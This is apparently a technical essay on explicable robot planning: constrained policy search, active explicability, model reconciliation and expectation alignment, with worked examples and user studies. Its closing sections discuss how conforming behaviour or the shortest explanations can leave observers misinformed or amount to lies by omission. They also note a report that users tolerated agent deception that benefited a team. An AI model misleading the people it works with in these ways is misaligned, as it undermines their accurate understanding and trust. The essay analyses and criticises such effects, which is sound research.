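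An untrained agent can't yet do the task, so its return will usually be below the floor. SEPS training therefore probably begins with recovery steps, and the observer's expectations start to matter only once the return reaches $d_0$. Until then, the agent isn't meeting all its constraints, although Hanni and colleagues present safety during learning as a main reason for choosing this algorithm.

Even from a good starting policy, the theoretical guarantee is weak. Achiam and colleagues prove that after one exact update the average cost is at most

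$$d_i + \frac{\sqrt{2\varepsilon}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_i}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\epsilon_i$ is the largest change in expected cost, over all states, from taking one action with the new policy and then returning to the old one. With their own settings ($\gamma = 0.995$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$), the second term is about 5,600 times $\epsilon_i$. If $\epsilon_i$ is only 0.01, the cost could exceed its limit by 56, when the limits in their tasks were 10 or less. Their experiments went far better than this worst case, and in the simplest tasks the cost settled almost exactly at the limit. They also tried an older method that adjusts the multiplier gradually during training. It usually met the constraint in the end, but not throughout.

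### Expectations without variety

SEPS leaves out the entropy terms that rewarded variety in EPS, and the effect depends on the floor. In the three-route example, the observer's probabilities are 0.1 for A, 0.7 for B and 0.2 for C. With a floor of 9, the drone under SEPS would alternate between A and B and never take C, although the observer considers C twice as likely as A. With the entropy terms, it would take C on 27% of flights and A and B on about 36% each. With a floor of 8 or lower, the drone under SEPS would always take B, whereas with the entropy terms it would take each route with the probability she assigns it.

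Someone who watches many flights might notice that C never occurs. The alternation between A and B doesn't make up for this, because it results from the performance floor and has little to do with what the observer expects.

### The simulated robots

Hanni and colleagues tested SEPS on two tasks from Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments for studying safe reinforcement learning, and averaged eight runs per method. For both tasks, they assumed $u_H$ had already been learned and wrote it themselves instead of learning it from participants. The experiments therefore test the optimiser but not whether human comparisons can supply a good enough $u_H$.

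In PointGoal, a small robot has to reach a goal without entering hazardous areas. The imagined observer doesn't know about the hazards but thinks that some boxes on the course are fragile. The task-only agent took the shortest path and pushed a box out of the way. The preference-only agent and an EPS agent with $\lambda = 2$ avoided the boxes but drove through the hazards. The SEPS agent avoided the boxes and the hazards and reached the goal.

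This comparison mainly confirms that a safety limit is useful, because none of the other agents had information about the hazards. Hanni and colleagues report that SEPS beat all three on task return and on surrogate reward. A properly trained task-only agent can't have a lower return than SEPS, since it maximises return without constraints, and a properly trained preference-only agent can't have a lower surrogate reward for the same reason. The rival agents therefore can't have reached their best policies. They used a different training algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, which may account for part of the difference.

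PointButton is a fairer test. The robot has to reach a goal without hitting moving obstacles, and it can earn extra reward by pressing two buttons on the way. The engineered reward penalises it for moving away from the goal. The surrogate reward is the same except that it has no such penalty, so the imagined observer expects the robot to press both buttons first. Hanni and colleagues compared SEPS with two variants that had the same safety limit but no floor:

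| Method | Objective | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| SEPS | $u_H$, with a floor | Presses the nearer button, then goes to the goal |
| SEPS without the floor | $u_H$ | Presses both buttons, then goes to the goal |
| Weighted sum without the floor | $r_A$ and $u_H$, with $\lambda = 3$ | Presses the nearer button, but makes random detours |

All three variants avoided the obstacles, but the two without the floor had a poor task return. The floor clearly changed the robot's behaviour in the intended way. The weighted sum's failure is harder to interpret, because Hanni and colleagues report only one weight and another might have worked. Since a floor corresponds to some trade-off weight, the two approaches should reach much the same policies if the training is good enough. The experiment suggests that the floor is easier to train with, but establishing this would require testing a range of weights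 and floors.

The floor was $d_0 = 0.0$ and the safety limit was $d_1 = 2.5$. Hanni and colleagues consider these values intuitive, because the robot may stray from the goal as long as its expected return stays above 0. But a return of 0 has no natural meaning here, because the point where the rewards for the goal and the buttons cancel the penalties for moving away depends on how large the designer made each of them. Someone would find it hard to choose a sensible floor from the reward function alone, but could do so after watching robots with returns of −10, 0 and 10.

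### A robot at the dinner table

In the physical experiment, a UR5 robot arm helped a user set a table. Its task was to put a cup anywhere on the table, but the user expected the cup to be placed nearby, and a glass, represented by an empty plastic bottle, was in the way. The task-only robot put the cup down next to the glass. The preference-only robot reached towards the user and knocked the glass over. The robot using the weighted sum without a floor picked up the glass, moved it aside and then delivered the cup. The SEPS robot gently pushed the glass out of the way and put the cup near the user, which took fewer movements.

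The experiment shows that a real arm can carry out the plans. It does not test SEPS in continuous spaces, because the objects had preset locations and the researchers had calibrated the robot's motions beforehand. It also does not show whether people would find the behaviour explicable. A diner might be as surprised by a robot pushing a full glass across the table as by one putting the cup in the wrong place. Hanni and colleagues leave a study with human participants to future work.

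### When the limits fail or conflict

Like a performance floor, a safety limit on an average can hide rare disasters. With $d_1 = 2.5$, a robot is exactly at its limit if it has no collisions on nine runs out of ten and a total cost of 25 on the tenth. Hanni and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest either *shielding*, in which a separate program blocks unsafe actions as they arise, or a measure of risk that gives more weight to the worst runs.

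The floor and the safety limits can also conflict. Suppose the drone's designer sets a floor of 45, which the drone can meet only by flying the curve on at least five flights out of six. If the curve crosses a busy road and a safety limit forbids that, the best remaining path is the zigzag, which has a return of only 20, so no policy satisfies both constraints. The recovery steps would then alternate between restoring one constraint and restoring the other, or cancel out. Hanni and colleagues note that the designer would have to lower the floor, and that it is hard to know by how much.

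The designer could first train an agent on task return and the safety limits alone. Its return would show roughly how high the floor can be, and the designer could then decide how much of that return to give up for explicability. This takes an extra training run, which the designer would have to repeat whenever the wind or anything else changed the best return the drone could safely achieve.

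## When the observer's expectations are wrong or change

EPS assumes that the observer's false belief does not easily change while she watches the agent. Gong and Zhang consider this reasonable when the belief comes from a lasting cognitive bias, such as the one they saw in drivers who trusted their brakes on sleet. But an observer can also be wrong because she lacks information. The drone's observer, for example, doesn't know about the wind, but she may learn of it from a weather report or from the way the drone flies. Gong and Zhang accept that in such cases the agent would have to monitor her belief.

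### How the surrogate reward goes out of date

The surrogate reward $u_H$ reflects what the observer believed when she answered the questions. In the battery example, with $\beta = 0.05$, news of the wind reverses her expectations:

| Path | True return | Her probability, believing the air is still | Her probability, knowing about the wind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | −200 | 57% | almost 0 |
| Zigzag | 20 | 35% | 18% |
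| Curve | 50 | 8% | 82% |

A function fitted to her old answers still scores the zigzag 1.5 higher than the curve, when it should now score it 1.5 lower. With $\lambda = 100$, the drone would keep zigzagging and lose 30 points of return on every flight, even though the observer now expects the curve.

New questions correct this only slowly if the old answers stay in the data. She used to pick the zigzag over the curve in 82% of comparisons and now picks it in 18%. With equal numbers of old and new answers, the best-fitting function rates the two paths the same, though she never did. The program would have to detect the change, perhaps from a sudden drop in how well $u_H$ predicts her answers, and then discard the old answers.

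An observer's belief that changes mid-flight is harder to handle because the network receives only the current state and action. It gives a sharp turn the same value whether the observer has already seen three such turns or none.

### Planning for a belief that changes

In *Generating Active Explicable Plans in Human-Robot Teaming* (Hanni and Zhang, 2021), the robot predicts how its actions will change what the observer expects. In one example, a robot fetches valuables from a burning building. Its supervisor expects it to take the shortest route, but the robot is sensitive to heat and has to avoid long corridors near the fire. If it first collects an item that lets it avoid such a corridor, she can infer that it is keeping away from the fire, and a later detour around the flames will make sense to her. The robot's most efficient plan starts the same way but then takes a short passage close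 to the fire, which would confuse her again. The plan that is better for her is slightly less efficient but avoids the fire consistently.

The method works with fixed plans and deterministic actions. It starts from a list of facts about the robot that the observer may have wrong. With $k$ such facts there are $2^k$ possible models, and $b_t(M)$ is the probability that she holds model $M$ after seeing $t$ actions. The update after action $a_t$ is

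$$b_t(M) \propto \sum_{M'} b_{t-1}(M') \sum_{\bar M} P(\bar M)\, P(M \mid M', \bar M)\, P(a_t \mid \bar M)$$

Here $M'$ is the model she held before, and $\bar M$ is a temporary model she considers to explain what she has just seen. The last factor is the probability of the action under that explanation, assuming a noisily rational robot. The middle factor describes how she merges the explanation with her earlier view.

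Suppose the drone's observer gives wind a 10% chance and then sees a curve, treated here as a single action. She expects a curve with probability 8% in still air and 82% in wind. Judged from the curve alone, with both explanations equally likely at the start, wind is 91% likely. If she is as likely to keep her old model as to adopt this new explanation, her belief in wind rises to about 51%. The probability she gives a curve then rises from 15% before this flight to 45% for the next, so the efficient path will surprise her much less.

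The *active explicability score* of a plan with $T$ actions is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \sum_M b_t(M)\, P(a_t \mid M)$$

and the planner maximises this score minus the plan's weighted cost. In the published formulas, $b_t$ already takes account of $a_t$, so the score judges each action with hindsight. The first curve gets 45%, not 15%. That is closer to how well she can make sense of an action than to how much she expected it.

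### The taxi study

Hanni and Zhang first tested the method in Blocksworld, a standard planning problem about stacking blocks, with a simulated observer and 16 possible models. Over ten problems, the observer's belief in the true model rose steadily but slowly, because the models were so similar that most actions fitted all of them. It still rose, though less, with up to 40% noise in the observations. They compared plans on four problems. The active plan had the same cost as the optimal plan on all four and a higher score on only one, so these results are little evidence about the trade-off.

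In the more informative test, 60 participants recruited online, 20 for each schedule, watched a taxi choose four guests to drive to a convention centre. Distant guests paid double. The participants learned that it was early morning, which suggested light traffic, and that the taxi had current traffic information. Traffic was actually heavy. Hanni and Zhang asked them about the traffic at the start and after each choice.

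| Schedule | Guests chosen | Payoff | Active explicability score | What participants came to believe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Two distant, two near | 5.2 | 0.123 | Mixed answers |
| Explicable, fixed belief | Four distant | −2.4 | 0.161 | Light traffic |
| Active explicable | One distant, three near | 4.2 | 0.143 | Heavy traffic |

The active schedule earned most of the optimal payoff and led people to the correct belief. They revised their beliefs within four observations, which is useful evidence against a fixed $u_H$. The instructions may partly explain this result, though, since participants already knew that traffic could influence the taxi's decisions. Hanni and Zhang conclude that the schedule was still explicable, but they based this on the calculated scores and did not ask participants how expected each choice was.

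The objective doesn't reward true beliefs. The schedule that misled people has the highest score because it agreed with what they already thought. If payoff counts as negative cost, the planner would choose the active schedule only when the weight on payoff is between about 0.003 and 0.02. Below that range, it would choose the schedule that leaves people misinformed and loses money.

### Explaining instead of conforming

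The agent can also correct the belief directly. In their book, Sreedharan and colleagues call this *model reconciliation*. An explanation is a set of changes to the human's model that makes the robot's best plan the best plan in her model too. To find the shortest explanation, a program starts from her model and searches by making one change at a time, each bringing it closer to the robot's.

One of their examples is a warehouse robot that has to tuck in its arm before it moves. A user who doesn't know this sees a pointless extra step, and telling her only that moving requires a tucked arm is enough to justify it. But if she later learns that the robot must also crouch before moving, and doesn't learn that tucking the arm makes it crouch, the plan will seem to lack a step. A longer explanation that covers crouching would still justify the plan whatever else she learned.

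In one user study, most participants used such explanations to correctly judge whether a robot's plans were valid and optimal. In another, participants explained plans themselves, and most gave the shortest complete explanation when asked to say as little as possible. The book reports these results only as majorities, and the task was finding routes on a floor map, where a missing fact is easy to state.

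A robot can also combine the two approaches. For a plan $\pi$ and an explanation $E$, Sreedharan and colleagues minimise a weighted sum of three costs:

$$w_1\, c(\pi) + w_2\, c(E) + w_3\, I(\pi, E)$$

Three things count against a plan and its explanation: the cost of carrying out the plan, the cost of giving and understanding the explanation, and a penalty for whatever the observer still finds inexplicable. In one example, a rescue robot's commander is outside with an old map. The robot's best route uses a passage that she thinks is blocked, while the route she expects is actually blocked. Telling her both facts would justify the robot's choice. Alternatively, the robot could tell her only that her expected route is blocked and clear its way through some rubble, which would then be the best plan in her model.

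The following numbers are invented. The robot's own route costs 20 and the rubble route 35. Without an explanation, the penalty is 100 for the robot's own route and 20 for the rubble route. All three weights are 1.

| Route | Facts explained | Total at 5 per fact | Total at 18 per fact | Total at 50 per fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's own | 0 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Robot's own | 2 | **30** | 56 | 120 |
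| Rubble | 1 | 40 | **53** | 85 |
| Rubble | 0 | 55 | 55 | **55** |

When the communication cost per fact is low, the robot should explain both facts and take its own route. At a cost of 50, it should explain nothing and clear the rubble, which is also the book's answer. At 18, a mixture of the two is best.

Explanation is more worthwhile when a task is repeated, because the observer needs to hear a lasting fact only once. The drone that zigzags instead of curving loses 30 points per flight, so even an explanation with a one-time penalty of 50 points would be worth giving by the second flight. If the wind changed every hour, the observer would need a new explanation each time. Changing the surroundings also takes effort only once. Sreedharan and colleagues describe a restaurant robot that can't fit between two tables, although the customers expect it to go that way. A pair of barriers would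 lead the customers to expect the longer route.

Some actions show the observer what the robot would otherwise have to explain. If the robot opens a door that the commander believed to be locked, she can see that it wasn't, and a planner that takes this into account can leave the fact out of its explanation. Zhang (2022) describes a method that gives an explanation in parts while the robot carries out the plan.

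The main obstacle to explanation for an EPS agent is that it can't identify which of the observer's beliefs to correct. Its surrogate reward indicates that she finds a curve unexpected, but not whether she is wrong about the wind, the battery or the destination. Model reconciliation requires a separate model of her beliefs in terms she understands, and EPS avoids estimating one.

### Working back from a reward to the outcomes behind it

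False beliefs also affect the instructions people give. In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) consider a user who writes a reward function because she expects it to produce certain outcomes. They describe each expectation as a limit on how often the agent visits a set of states. For example, the frequency must be zero for a hazard and above zero for a goal. The reward is misspecified if an optimal policy for it in the real environment violates at least one of these expectations.

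They show that correcting the reward may be impossible. Suppose one switch leads to safety and the other to danger, and the user has them the wrong way round. Any reward that she considers correct will make the agent press the dangerous switch, and any reward that makes it press the safe one will look wrong to her. The outcome she wants, safety, is the same in both models. Mechergui and Sreedharan therefore try to recover the outcome:

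1. The program takes the user's reward and her model of the environment, which it must already know, and considers every policy that would be optimal if she were right.
2. States that none of these policies visits are *possibly forbidden*. States that all of them visit are *possible goals*. The program checks each state with a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem.
3. In the real model, it looks for a policy that reaches all the possible goals and avoids all the possibly forbidden states.
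4. If there is no such policy, it asks the user about the states that cause the conflict: must the agent avoid this one, or visit that one?
5. It updates the lists and repeats the search until it finds a policy, runs out of states to ask about or establishes that her expectations can't all be met.

The list of possibly forbidden states includes those that the user never mentioned because she thought the agent couldn't reach them.

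Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the algorithm on five kinds of grid world with up to 144 squares. It needed between 1.4 and 14.25 questions on average, depending on the grid, and took less than four minutes. A competing query method solved none of the problems within 30 minutes. A simplified version of inverse reward design, which infers an intended reward from the stated one, took less than a second but violated between 0.9 and 6 expectations on average. The simplified method was at a disadvantage because it couldn't ask questions and treated every possible goal or forbidden state as a real one. A program supplied all the answers, so the results show that the search is practical on small grids but don't show whether people can answer such questions reliably.

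EPS tries to reproduce the trajectories an observer expects, including the parts that follow from her mistakes, whereas expectation alignment uses knowledge of those mistakes to remove their effect. For the drone, the algorithm would first treat points along the straight path as possible goals, since the best flight in still air passes through them. It would then ask the user whether the drone had to visit them. If she said that only the landing pad mattered, the drone could fly the curve, even if it looked odd to her. Conversely, a car that brakes on sleet may do what its passenger expects and still cause the collision she expects it to avoid.

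### Does conforming keep people misinformed?

Explicable behaviour can keep an observer from learning that her expectations are wrong, because she sees only what she expects. For example, she may be 90% sure that the air is still when it is actually windy. A zigzag is about twice as likely in still air as in wind, so if she updates by Bayes' rule, three explicable zigzag flights raise her confidence to 98%. She may then send up a drone with 120 units of charge, which is enough for a zigzag in still air but 60 units short of what it needs in the wind.

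The taxi study directly supports this objection, since the schedule that conformed to people's beliefs left them thinking that traffic was light. It is only one study of one belief, and participants didn't have to make any decisions that depended on that belief. Still, the mechanism is simple, so it probably applies elsewhere.

Explanations can have the same problem. Sreedharan and colleagues note that the shortest explanation can be a lie by omission, because it may rely on the listener's other false beliefs. They also report that lay users seemed open to deception by an agent when the deception was guaranteed to benefit the team. But an agent can rarely guarantee that, and they suspect that people would judge a robot that had lied more harshly than one that had made an honest mistake.

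The reply to the objection is that surprises have drawbacks too, and that optimal behaviour doesn't necessarily inform the people watching. In the taxi study, the optimal schedule left people with mixed views of the traffic, and they reported a higher workload than those who saw the active schedule ($p = 0.016$). However, people who saw the schedule that conformed to the initial belief also reported a higher workload than those who saw the active one, although this difference was less certain ($p = 0.064$).

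The evidence that some biases resist correction is weaker. The driving study shows that the word "sleety" wasn't enough to change what people expected of the brakes. Gong and Zhang don't report telling participants that braking would fail, or checking whether they still expected it to work after watching it fail several times. Without such tests, it is hard to tell whether people have a lasting bias or just hadn't been told how the brakes would behave. The choice also depends on what the observer will do with her belief. A passer-by who is wrong about the wind loses nothing if the drone flies as she expects, but an operator who decides how much charge to load needs to be told about the wind.
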